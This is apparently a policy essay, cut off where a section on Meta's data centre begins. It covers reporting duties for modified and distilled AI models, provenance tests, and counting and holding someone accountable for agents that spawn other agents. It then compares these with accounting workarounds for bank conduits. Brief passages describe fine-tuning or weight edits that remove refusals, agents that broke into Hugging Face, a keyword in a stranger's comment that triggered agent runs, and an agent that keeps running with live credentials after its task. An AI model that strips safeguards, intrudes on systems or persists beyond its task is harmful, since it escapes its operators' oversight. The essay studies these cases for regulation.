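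Changing a model may not require any training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety* proposes restoring refusals by editing the weights directly, and builds on earlier work that removed refusals the same way. Measuring training compute would not detect either change.

These findings concern whether a model refuses requests, but the danger also depends on what it can do. A powerful model that stops refusing can give expert advice that a weak one never learned. Fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken refusals this much. The method tested in *RefusalGuard* preserved them far better than the methods it was compared with, while the models remained useful for their new tasks. Still, the evidence shows that using little compute doesn't prove a modification is safe.

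The alternative is to test what the altered model does. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A regulator could compare the two models' abilities or their answers to the same questions, or use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of new data. Either way, it would have to choose a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that lets a developer predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon.

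Hacker and Holweg would combine the one-third rule with a short review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the review found a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would fail it, however little compute it used. This approach fits the evidence better than a compute threshold alone. Its weakness is that the modifier carries out the review and takes on new duties if it finds a major risk, which gives it a reason not to find one.

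### Counting the compute behind a student

Distillation raises a different problem, because most of the computation behind a student's abilities may have gone into its teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that the student's total should include the computation used to train the teacher. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose answers the company had used to improve V3.

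Suppose Larkfield trained Wren 2 with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distils it into a small model, Wren Mini. Training Wren Mini takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running Wren 2 to produce the answers it learns from takes another 2 × 10²⁴.

| What counts | Wren Mini's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also running the teacher, as in the European guidelines | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also training the teacher, as Casper and colleagues propose | 2.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

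Wren Mini falls below both the American and the European thresholds on the first two counts, and above both on the third. The European Commission expressly excludes the computation used to train a teacher model, but includes the computation used to generate non-public training data, including answers the developer later discards.

Counting the teacher's compute stops Larkfield from moving most of a project's compute into a model that isn't counted. But it also covers student models that pose no danger. If Larkfield distilled Wren 2 into a tiny model that only corrected spelling, that model's total would still exceed 2 × 10²⁶. Hacker and Holweg suggest a better rule, which would presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its teacher's abilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. Larkfield could then rebut the presumption by showing that the model can only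 correct spelling.

Casper and colleagues would have an outside developer count only the computation from its own work, purchases and partnerships. An outside developer that paid for Wren 2's answers would probably count the computation behind those answers but not the training of Wren 2. If Larkfield had released Wren 2's weights for free, an outside developer that downloaded them would count nothing for the teacher. Three identical students could therefore have three different totals. Casper and colleagues would exempt free resources because records of how others made an open model are often poor, and because anyone can already use the model. They suggest an exception for models that the same developer released recently, for instance within six months, because otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free. Their definition of a developer includes formal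 partners, which would prevent two companies from lowering their totals by splitting the work by contract.

They would also let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developers justify the omission in an auditable report. Without that exemption, a company just under the threshold would have a reason to skip safety training.

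Unlike the state laws, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, so that nobody has to remeasure a model after each round of fine-tuning. For the insurer, the two methods give almost the same total. But counting only the main run would leave out a company that did most of its training after that run, so the state laws' broader count is safer.

### Tracing a model to its ancestor

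An agency can apply rules about derivative models only if it can find out what a model came from. Whoever modified the model may not disclose its origin, or may not know it. Researchers have developed tests that compare a suspect model's answers with those of a possible ancestor, without access to the suspect model's weights.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. So 5–10% of the models that the test identified as derivatives were not, and the test missed 10–20% of the real ones. Those rates are good enough to decide which models to investigate, but they could mislead an agency that screened every model it could find. Suppose the test finds 90 of 100 derivatives and wrongly flags 10 of 100 unrelated models, which gives a precision of 90%. If an agency then ran it on 1,000 models, only 20 of which came from Wren 2,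 it would expect these results:

- real derivatives flagged: 90% × 20 = 18
- unrelated models flagged: 10% × 980 = 98

Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16%, would be derivatives of Wren 2.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test whose user can set the maximum rate of false accusations in advance. Language models retain recent training examples better than earlier ones, so a derivative carries traces of the order in which its ancestor was trained on the data. The test checks for that order, so the ancestor's developer has to supply its training records. To confirm a suspicion about Wren 2, an agency would need Larkfield's help.

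The method in *Stemma* (2026) also needs detailed access to the ancestor model but only text from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. Someone who modifies a model and wants to avoid reporting it is the most likely to do this, so these tests can support a duty to disclose a model's ancestor but can't replace it.

### Hosted fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer is well placed to report on the result. Larkfield holds the weights of the insurer's version, can run the same safety tests on it as on Wren 2, and can withdraw it. The European Commission mentions control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model in this situation. If Larkfield counts as the modifier on that basis, the insurer's version is part of Wren 2's lifecycle and the one-third test does not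 apply.

Hacker and Holweg give the economic argument for this arrangement when they defend duties on original developers in general. The original developer can often prevent a problem more cheaply than a thousand downstream companies can.

Yet Hacker and Holweg also argue that the original provider often will not, and must not, know about a customer's fine-tuning. The insurer's claims files contain medical and financial details that Larkfield may have no right to read. Larkfield can see that the new version refuses fewer harmful requests, but not whether the insurer uses it to draft letters or to reject claims. Hacker and Holweg would therefore have the developer test the base model on general measures and the customer test its own version in the setting where it will be used. If something goes wrong, running the same request on the unaltered model helps to show whether the developer or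 the customer caused it.

For catastrophic risk, Larkfield is on balance the better company to hold responsible for reporting. It could test every hosted version automatically without reading anyone's files, then file one report on Wren 2 and its variants, with separate entries only for versions whose refusals or dangerous abilities had changed by more than a set amount. Casper and colleagues mention regulating whole families of models as one way to avoid repeating duties for near-identical versions. The insurer would have to tell Larkfield about serious incidents and major changes of use.

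### Downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of those advantages. If Larkfield released Wren 2 for download, it could not see who fine-tuned it, test the results or shut them down. If Larkfield had to report on every derivative, it would have to describe models it may never hear of. Contract terms are also less useful here. Orrick warns that an open model could lose its exemption from some European duties if its developer requires modifiers to report back, because the exemption depends on users being free to modify and share the model. The warning matters mainly for smaller models, since the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

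The modifier knows what it changed and is the only party that can test the result before using it. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation fine-tuning a powerful model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the new model, because the original provider did not make it. But many of the modifiers who would take on duties are small firms or individuals who can't afford an expensive evaluation, and an agency could not check thousands of them.

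The original developer should still report on what it can foresee. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller ones, and the fine-tuning experiments give it good reason to expect that some users will remove the safeguards. Before publishing the weights, Larkfield could fine-tune Wren 2 itself and report how dangerous the model was once it stopped refusing. It would need to do this only once, and it could not withdraw the weights after release.

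A modifier should report separately if it offers its version to others and passes the compute limit, deliberately removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability. It could rely on Larkfield's report for everything it had not changed. A company that fine-tuned the model on recipes would only have to name Wren 2 as the ancestor. Some modifiers will not do even that, so if an unlabelled model is involved in a disaster and a provenance test traces it to Wren 2, Larkfield should report the connection, even if it knows nothing else about the model.

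## Agents that start other agents

Everyone at Larkfield knows that its forty agents run on Wren 3, so nobody needs a provenance test for them. But the number of agents can change from minute to minute, and no person chooses it. A law that required reports on agents would first have to define what counts as an agent.

### How one agent starts others

To start another agent, software sends the model a new request with its own instructions. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its coding tool Claude Code, describes the process:

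1. A person gives the main agent a task, such as finding the cause of a fault.
2. The main agent writes a message describing part of the task. The software opens a *subagent*, which works from that message and normally sees nothing of the earlier conversation.
3. The subagent receives tools and permissions. By default it has the main conversation's permission settings, often with fewer tools. The person who defines it can also connect it to an outside service that the main agent cannot reach.
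4. The subagent works alone. It can start subagents of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation.
5. It returns a summary, and the main agent combines the summaries into an answer.

By default, Claude can run 20 subagents at once, with no limit on the total. For larger jobs, it writes a short program that starts the agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one run of such a program typically uses dozens to hundreds of agents and can use up to 1,000. Google has a similar feature, *Swarm (/swarm)*, in which named agents divide a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work.

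When an agent starts other agents, nobody has listed them beforehand. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of agents, treats this as a key difference from older systems with a fixed set of agents.

Agents are starting larger groups of other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could start up to 100 subagents, and the next version 300. In November, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. Anthropic's first such proof, published in September, had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, though the later team started with 47 smaller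 results from that work.

### What counts as one agent

Agents are hard to count even by the obvious unit, the *instance*, which is a single running copy of an agent. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system, one long-running process may browse the web for one task and review other agents' work for the next, with the software changing its instructions and tools each time. In Claude Code, by contrast, one agent on the progress screen may represent up to six attempts, because Anthropic's software restarts an agent in a large run from the same instructions up to five times if it stops producing output.

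Tasks are no easier to count, because large ones contain smaller ones. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) explains that planner agents at the coding company Cursor keep splitting a goal into pieces until worker agents can carry them out. A regulator could call the whole goal or any of those pieces "the task".

A third unit is the *configuration*, a combination of model, tools and permissions that any number of agents can share. *AOrchestra* (2026) defines an agent similarly, as a set of instructions, context, tools and a model that the main agent can choose while it works. A reporting rule would have to leave out instructions and context, because they differ for almost every agent and would make each one a separate configuration. The last possible unit is the whole operation, meaning everything that follows from one request.

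### One request, fifty agents

Suppose an online shop asks its coding agent to replace its payment software. The shop built the agent itself. It pays Larkfield for the model Wren 2 and an unrelated company, Oakmere, for a cheaper model called Tern. The lead agent divides the program into 12 parts. For each part, three agents write rival versions and a fourth picks the best. A final agent then installs the result. No agent runs for more than an hour.

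| Role | Agents | Model | Tools and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 | Wren 2 | Read the code, start other agents |
| Writers | 36 | Tern | Edit files, run tests |
| Reviewers | 12 | Wren 2 | Read the code |
| Installer | 1 | Wren 2 | Change the live payment system |

This division of labour is realistic. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coking* reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 planned the work and Cursor's own cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the rest.

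The number of reports depends on both the unit and who has to file.

| Unit | Number | If the models' developers report | If the shop reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 50 | Larkfield 14, Oakmere 36 | 50 |
| Task handed out by the lead | 13 | Larkfield 13, Oakmere 12 | 13 |
| Configuration | 4 | Larkfield 3, Oakmere 1 | 4 |
| Whole operation | 1 | One each, both incomplete | 1 |

If each task is reported separately, the developers file 25 reports for 13 tasks, because each of the 12 parts uses both models and the remaining task uses one. Under current state laws, nobody would have to report the request unless something went badly wrong, because the shop has not trained a model and nobody has released a new one.

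Neither developer could fully describe the operation anyway, because only the shop can see all of it. If a writer running on Tern put a flaw into the payment software, Larkfield would see only an ordinary review and installation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also ran on two models, but both belonged to OpenAI, so it had the records for both.

### The volume objection

A rule that required a report on every agent would bury regulators. If the shop makes 200 requests like this one every day, a 90-day quarter contains:

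- 50 × 200 × 90 = 900,000 instances
- 13 × 200 × 90 = 234,000 tasks
- 200 × 90 = 18,000 operations
- 4 configurations

At ten minutes each, the reports on instances for just one customer, the shop, would take 150,000 hours, or 75 years of one person's work.

A report can instead cover configurations and totals. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for most events involving non-public models, and would let companies combine and anonymise their reports. The shop could describe its four configurations once a quarter and add the number of operations, the most agents running at once, and how often a person or a monitor had to stop one. Its software could count these automatically. Claude Code already displays a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents.

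Totals would hide the one agent in 900,000 that did serious harm, so the shop would still have to report incidents individually. It would also have to limit the number of configurations. If an agent can have any combination of ten optional tools, a single model has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. The shop could instead group agents by what they can reach, such as the code, the internet or the payment system, and assess the most powerful version in each group.

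A list of configurations can also miss dangers that come from combining them. Suppose one agent can read customers' card numbers but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't read card numbers. Neither could leak the numbers by itself, but together they could if they shared a message board like Google's or a database like the one Martin's thousand agents used. Kwon and Casper warn that groups of systems can behave in ways that none of their members would alone, and that no single checkpoint catches the combined risk. The shop should put all four configurations in one report and show which can start, instruct or send information to the others.

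### Agents under the EU AI Act

*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. The Act divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the *deployer*, which in European law means whoever uses the system. According to the paper, agents widen the existing gaps between what these parties know.

In the example, Larkfield and Oakmere provide the models. The shop is probably both system provider and deployer, because it built the coding agent for its own use. A tool that writes software for a shop is unlikely to be high-risk. If the models are powerful enough to pose systemic risk, the heaviest duties would therefore fall on Larkfield and Oakmere, which know least about what the agents did.

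Nannini and Smith (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, rather than to classify its architecture. The shop's inventory would include the installation, the payment system, the customers who pay through it, and the code that goes to Larkfield and Oakmere. It would be much the same whether the lead agent started 50 agents or 500. But because the lead creates agents as it works, the shop would have to list what it allows the lead to create and connect, not just what the lead created last time.

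Nannini and Smith also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Its provider would therefore need records of what the agent did as well as an inventory.

### Public inventories

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. Eight of the facts concern safety, for a total of 240 safety entries. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%).

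| Safety information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Information on all eight safety questions | 1 (Claude Code) |

A company with an empty entry may have run tests and kept the results private, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check the entries. Even so, the figures suggest that voluntary disclosure leaves out most of what an agency would want to know. Most of the safety information that companies publish is about models, although an agent's tools, memory and planning also affect how safe it is.

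The index would not help with Larkfield's forty agents, because it excludes products that a company uses only internally. It also has one entry per product, so Claude Code appears once whether a customer runs one agent or a thousand. For platforms where customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version that a customer could easily set up. An agency could use the same method to keep a list of configurations short.

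### Identifiers and activity records

An outsider who finds an agent on a website often can't tell whose it is. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index publish a stable name and set of network addresses that websites can use to recognise them. Six present themselves as ordinary web browsers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does the most to identify itself, cryptographically signing every web request so that the receiving site can confirm where it came from.

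Such a signature identifies the product, but an investigator also needs to know which operation the agent belonged to and who was running it. The shop could give each operation a number, and give each agent its own number and the number of the agent that started it. Larkfield and Oakmere could store the operation number with their records of each request. After an incident, an agency could combine the two companies' records and trace the flaw from the Tern agent that wrote it to the Wren 2 agent that installed it. This would serve some of the purposes of the digital certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose, without creating a new kind of company.

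Software already produces much of the necessary record. For large runs in Claude Code, Anthropic saves the program that started the agents and shows each agent's instructions, recent tool use and result. The record for ordinary subagents is less complete because two built-in types return no identifying number when they finish. Storing these records costs far less than having people write reports. The shop could keep them for a fixed period and hand them over only when an agency asks. Some would contain customers' data or trade secrets, which is another reason not to send them all to a regulator.

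### Who answers for a spawned agent

Identifiers can link an agent to an operation, but the law must also specify who is responsible for that operation. The simplest choice is whoever set the task. That works for the shop, because one of its engineers typed the request, but it doesn't work when the agent that starts another acts without instruction.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition that can join a discussion of a fault without being asked. Cognition's Silas Alberti predicts that within a year or two, 90% of agent sessions will begin with the agent finding a problem. Cognition sells such agents, and the forecast appears in a customer story that promotes the model behind them. But Claude Code also has a setting that lets Claude plan a large run for every substantial task without waiting for a request.

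The person who triggers a run may even be a stranger. In earlier versions of Claude Code, a keyword could start a large run even if it appeared in someone's comment on a proposed code change. Anthropic has since limited the keyword to prompts the user types. Under the old behaviour, a rule based on who set the task could have made the commenter responsible. The two-part control test is more sensible because it assigns the agents to the company that gave them standing permission to act and can withdraw it.

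Another option is to attribute agents to whoever pays for the computation. In Claude Code, subagents' requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, so an account's usage can reveal agents that nobody listed. Payment is less useful when an operation involves another company's model, because one company's model can do most of the work while another's accounts for most of the cost. In Cursor's test with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as planner, the planner produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for two thirds of the $1,339 cost. Cursor's Composer 2.5, which did most of the work, is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a third company contributed as well.

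Cursor designed that test, ran the agents and could stop them all, so it is the natural company to report on the operation under the control test. Anthropic could change or withdraw only its own model. The altered control test makes the model's developer the lead reporter by default, which would produce two lead reporters here. A better rule for mixed operations would make whoever runs the software that starts the agents the lead reporter. If that party is too small to file, as the shop probably is, the developer of the lead agent's model could file instead, using information from the shop. Claude Code's own workers don't raise the problem of two lead reporters because, as Anthropic explains, they are all Claude sessions.

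The third candidate is whoever issued the credentials, such as the password to the payment system. Credentials tend to spread through a group of agents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate, reproduces instructions under which subagents inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions unless their settings override this. In Claude Code, if a user grants a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, the permission also applies to the main conversation. Whoever issued the credentials can therefore cut off many agents at once.

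This matters most when an agent keeps running after its task. Suppose the installer starts a fifty-first agent to check the payment system every hour, and the engineer who requested the work then leaves the shop. The task is over, but the password still works and the shop still pays the bill. Under the control test, the agent counts as the shop's even if everyone there has forgotten about it, because the shop can cancel the password. Stopping the agent itself may be harder. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four act autonomously without one. If credentials expired at the end of each task unless a person renewed them, a forgotten agent would soon lose its access.

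When an agent breaks into somebody else's system, its credentials are poor evidence of whose agent it is, because the password it uses may belong to the victim. The compute account is better evidence, unless the agent is also running on stolen computing power. In that case, an agency would need the activity records to find out which agent started it and who was last able to direct it.

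## How companies structured around the accounting tests

A control test seems harder to evade than an ownership test. An online shop could transfer its coding agents to a shell company and keep using them, but it could not give up every power over them and still get its work done. This claim can be checked against accounting, where companies have worked around the rules for special-purpose entities since Enron. In the best-documented cases, they exploited either FIN 46's expected-losses test, which was only a proxy for control, or an exemption from that test. The 2009 power test ended the most popular workaround. Companies can still get the result they want, but they usually have to give up some real decisions.

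### How a bank conduit worked

*Conduits* are special-purpose entities that sell short-term IOUs, called commercial paper, to buy loans and unpaid invoices. Banks developed them in the early 1980s to get their customers cheaper finance, according to Mohan, Manbeck and colleagues in *ABCP 2.0*. A manufacturer could sell its unpaid invoices to a conduit and get the cash at once.

By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, more than the $940 billion of US Treasury bills. The weakness in the design was that a typical conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old, because its paper fell due within 30 days while its assets took three to five years to pay off (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*).

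Investors considered the paper safe because the sponsor, the bank that ran the conduit, promised to repay them if the conduit could not. Under the most common promise, a *liquidity guarantee*, the sponsor did not have to pay once the conduit's assets were in default. But the contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a credit rating falling below investment grade. The paper nearly always came due before the assets met that definition, so the bank carried almost all the risk of bad loans.

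American regulators nonetheless treated these liquidity guarantees as covering only a temporary shortage of cash. A bank with $10 billion of loans on its balance sheet needed roughly $800 million of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. If a conduit held the same loans under a liquidity guarantee from the bank, the bank at first needed no capital for them.

### Selling the expected loss

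FIN 46 threatened this business because the sponsor usually bore most of a conduit's expected losses. In the autumn of 2003 the finance magazine CFO reported that most banks had chosen to restructure their conduits instead of consolidating them. They had considered three methods:

- In a *silo*, each company that had sold assets to the conduit put those assets back on its own balance sheet. Bank of America reportedly did this for about $6 billion of its $22 billion.
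- In a joint venture, three or more banks would merge their conduits so that none of them bore a majority of the losses. No bank had yet completed one, partly because each would have been exposed to its rivals' customers.
- With an *expected-loss note*, an outside investor put up a small sum and agreed to bear the first losses. This was by far the most popular method.

Suppose a bank sponsors a conduit with $10 billion of assets and sells a $10 million note to an investor. The bank guarantees the rest and estimates the chances of loss over the life of the assets as follows.

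| Outcome | Chance | Total loss | Investor pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 89.95% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A few loans fail | 10% | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Disaster | 0.05% | $1,000m | $10m | $990m |

FIN 46 measures losses from the average result, but here the average is so small that it makes little difference to count from zero:

- the investor's part: 10.05% × $10 million = $1.005 million
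- the bank's part: 0.05% × $990 million = $0.495 million

The investor bears 67% of the expected losses, so it must consolidate the conduit and put all $10 billion of assets on its own books, even though it can lose at most $10 million. The bank would pay 99% of the cost of a disaster.

This result depends on the bank's estimate of the chance of a disaster. If the chance is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 2,000, the investor's part is $1.02 million and the bank's is $1.98 million. The bank would then bear 66% and have to consolidate. Nobody can tell from a few years of experience which probability is right.

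The note is also cheap. At the 25% yearly return CFO used in its example, it would cost the bank $2.5 million a year, or $25,000 for every $100 million of assets. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reported that sponsors hoped to sell such notes to hedge funds. Hedge funds had no capital rules to meet, so having a conduit on their books was little burden to them.

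Other deals avoided the loss test. Asset Securitization Report's *VIEs and CDOs* described a plan for designers of collateralized debt obligations, entities that hold a pool of loans or bonds. The designers would argue that the equity exceeded the expected losses, and would let the equity investors replace the manager. Share votes would then determine who consolidated the entity.

*Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (Bens and Monahan, 2008) examines how the sponsors of highly leveraged conduits responded to FIN 46 and a similar Canadian rule. It identifies 13 banks that reported restructuring conduits to avoid consolidation. Acharya and colleagues cite that count and say it includes almost every American bank with a significant conduit business. Citigroup restructured two large conduits, which left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.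 By 2004, Bank of America ran $45.4 billion of conduits that it did not consolidate and $7.7 billion that it did.

Across the market, the notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets, the same proportion as in the example. Enron's Chewco had missed a fixed percentage, but these banks met their threshold. Because that threshold was half of the *expected* losses, a sponsor could sell the risk of small, likely losses and keep the risk of large, unlikely ones.

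### When the sponsor makes the estimate

Mellon, an American bank with $1.2 billion in its conduit, had not come close to a loss in 12 years. Its manager, Jonathan Widich, told CFO that based on past experience the expected loss was "clearly zero", but that the accountants would not accept zero. His team assumed that any asset whose credit rating fell would default, and ran thousands of simulated combinations of defaults and losses. They estimated an expected loss below 0.1% of assets, and Mellon's auditors accepted it. Mellon appears to have been careful and conservative, but its auditors had little to check the estimate against.

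The same kind of model came under much more strain at State Street, a Boston bank with four conduits. State Street's *10-Q* (2008), its quarterly report for September, set out who would bear any credit losses. Investors in "first-loss notes", another name for expected-loss notes, would bear them first, then State Street, and then the holders of the commercial paper.

| | December 2007 | September 2008 |
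|---|---|---|
| Conduit assets | $28.76bn | $25.50bn |
| First-loss notes | $32m | $67m |
| Notes as a share of assets | 0.11% | 0.26% |
| Fall in the assets' market value | $850m | $3.56bn |

By September 2008 the assets had lost more than fifty times the value of the notes. State Street had also committed to buy up to $25.22 billion of the conduits' assets if the conduits could not sell new paper, and early that year it had to buy $850 million of them for more than they were worth. It still concluded that the investors in the notes bore most of the expected losses, so it did not have to consolidate the conduits.

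State Street had a reasonable defence. Market prices had fallen partly because buyers had disappeared, and none of the conduits' assets had defaulted that year. An owner that held them to maturity might get most of its money back. But the conclusion came from the bank's own model, which used data from the credit-rating agencies. Its stress tests left out a simultaneous downgrade of every asset, which State Street considered remote. The bank also had an incentive to avoid consolidation, which would have cut one of its main capital ratios from 8.4% to 6.9%.

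Accountants had seen this danger a year earlier. Under the guidance in *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007), a sponsor that had to repeat the test needed to use the market's assumptions about defaults, even if it disagreed with them, and to allow for events it had once considered almost impossible. A sponsor that failed the new calculation could still avoid consolidating the conduit by reducing its share of the losses. State Street's conduits sold another $35 million of notes in the first half of 2008, although its model had not shown that they needed to.

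In May 2009 State Street brought the conduits onto its balance sheet. Asset Securitization Report's *State Street Makes Move to Bring ABCP Back on Balance Sheet* gives the assets' book value as $22.7 billion and their market value as $16.6 billion. The bank recorded an after-tax loss of about $3.7 billion but expected to recover most of that as interest over the life of the assets.

State Street's report gave the size of its commitments, the fall in the assets' value and the likely effect of consolidation on its capital, so the company was not hiding its position as Enron had. A careful reader in late 2008 could have worked out most of what the balance sheet left out.

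### Entities outside the test

GlobalCapital explained in 2003 that FIN 46 covered actively managed special-purpose entities, including many conduits, while a separate standard covered passive ones that held assets such as mortgages. A passive entity that met that standard's conditions was a *qualifying special-purpose entity*, and the company that had sold it the assets did not consolidate it.

Suppose a bank sold $500 million of mortgages to a qualifying trust, which could only collect the payments and pass them on to investors. The bank kept the riskiest $25 million slice, so it bore the first $25 million of losses. That stake would probably have required it to consolidate the trust under FIN 46, but qualifying trusts were exempt, so the bank reported only its slice.

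The exemption made sense for an entity whose documents settled every decision in advance, but a mortgage trust is passive only while people pay their mortgages. When a homeowner stops paying, somebody has to choose between selling the house and accepting lower payments, and in 2007 and 2008 those choices greatly affected how much investors got back. The FASB abolished the category in Statement 166, issued with Statement 167 in 2009. Whoever manages a trust's bad loans may now have the power that matters most.

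In July 2004 the banking regulators added another exemption, which let American banks leave conduit assets out of their main capital calculation even if FIN 46 made them consolidate the conduit. Banks had to hold only a tenth of the usual capital against a liquidity guarantee, or about $80 million for $10 billion of assets. A separate limit on total assets still depended on consolidation, so banks still had a reason to use the expected-loss notes. The volume of conduit paper had been flat since the FASB began its post-Enron review in late 2001, and it started growing again in late 2004.

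Europe's experience shows that consolidation alone would not have stopped the growth of conduits. International accounting standards required European banks to consolidate their conduits, but most of their regulators ignored that consolidation when setting capital requirements. At the start of 2007, the ten largest bank-run conduits all had European sponsors. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, and Acharya and colleagues found that no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the American one.

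American officials knew before the crisis that the consolidation rules needed more work. In June 2005 the SEC (2005) released a staff report on off-balance-sheet arrangements, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required. The staff examined the filings of 200 companies that had issued shares or bonds. According to CFO, they wanted the FASB to keep improving its guidance on special-purpose entities and to rethink the rules for leases and pensions. Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, notes that the staff defined "off-balance sheet" broadly enough to include ordinary shareholdings in other companies. A large total under that definition would therefore not show that companies were hiding debt.

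### Who paid in 2007 and 2008

The best way to tell whether a company reduced its risk or only moved it off the balance sheet is to see who paid when the assets went bad. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors began refusing to renew the commercial paper issued by conduits, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

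Acharya and colleagues used reports from the rating agency Moody's to track nearly every conduit through the end of 2008. They grouped the conduits by the strength of the sponsor's promise. A credit guarantee covered everything. An extendible note let the conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before repayment was due. A *structured investment vehicle* (SIV) also sold longer-term notes that nobody guaranteed. The table's last two columns are estimates that assume the assets lost 5% of their value.

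| Sponsor's promise | Paper, July 2007 | Share that defaulted | Loss to sponsors | Loss to investors in paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity guarantee | $844bn | 0% | $42.2bn | $0 |
| Credit guarantee | $204bn | 0% | $10.2bn | $0 |
| Extendible notes | $243bn | 7.4% | $11.3bn | $0.9bn |
| SIV | $104bn | 16.6% | $4.3bn | $0.9bn |
| All | $1,396bn | 2.5% | $68.0bn | $1.8bn |

Sponsors with liquidity guarantees had transferred almost no risk. Those with weaker promises had transferred some, and the table understates how much because it leaves out the SIVs' longer-term notes. The dollar figures are rough, since nobody has published the real losses on conduit assets. At a loss rate of 15%, the sponsors' losses would total about $204 billion.

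Some SIV sponsors took on more of the risk than their contracts required. Late in 2007, HSBC and Citigroup decided to take their SIVs' assets onto their own balance sheets, largely to protect their reputations and prevent forced sales. A test based only on written promises will miss this kind of support. Under the 2007 guidance, sponsors were to consider whether they had an economic incentive to step in when no contract required it, but that again required them to judge their own intentions.

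The evidence that banks used conduits to save capital is also fairly strong. Acharya and colleagues compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets rose by one standard deviation, its use of conduits with liquidity guarantees fell by about 40% of the average. They found no such link for credit guarantees, which protected investors in nearly the same way but saved the bank no capital. If banks had mainly wanted to help customers or invest in good assets, both kinds of conduit should have shown the same pattern.

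The result for the official capital ratio was weaker, with no clear relationship to conduit use. Acharya and colleagues expected this, because conduits raised the ratio and so made weak banks look stronger. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the measure regulators relied on could not have confirmed or refuted the theory.

Shareholders apparently recognized that banks bore the risk of their conduits. Among 88 listed banks, the shares of those whose conduit paper equalled their equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more in the three days around 9 August than the shares of those with no conduits.

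### Ordinary reasons to use a separate entity

Special-purpose entities also have legitimate uses. *Asset-Backed Securities* (Ayotte and Gaon, 2005) analyses one of their main benefits. If a company moves assets into an entity that its own bankruptcy cannot reach, people who lend against those assets do not have to compete with its other creditors. This can lower the cost of borrowing and lead to better investment decisions if the company goes bankrupt. The arrangement reduces the lenders' risk whether or not the company consolidates the entity.

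Leasing is another common use. Union Pacific, an American railroad, leases equipment from entities that exist only for that purpose. According to a Hudson Labs digest of company filings, it runs and maintains the equipment but does not consolidate the entities, because it does not control decisions that could materially affect the equipment's value. Meta has used similar reasoning for a much larger asset.

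### Meta's data centre and the power test

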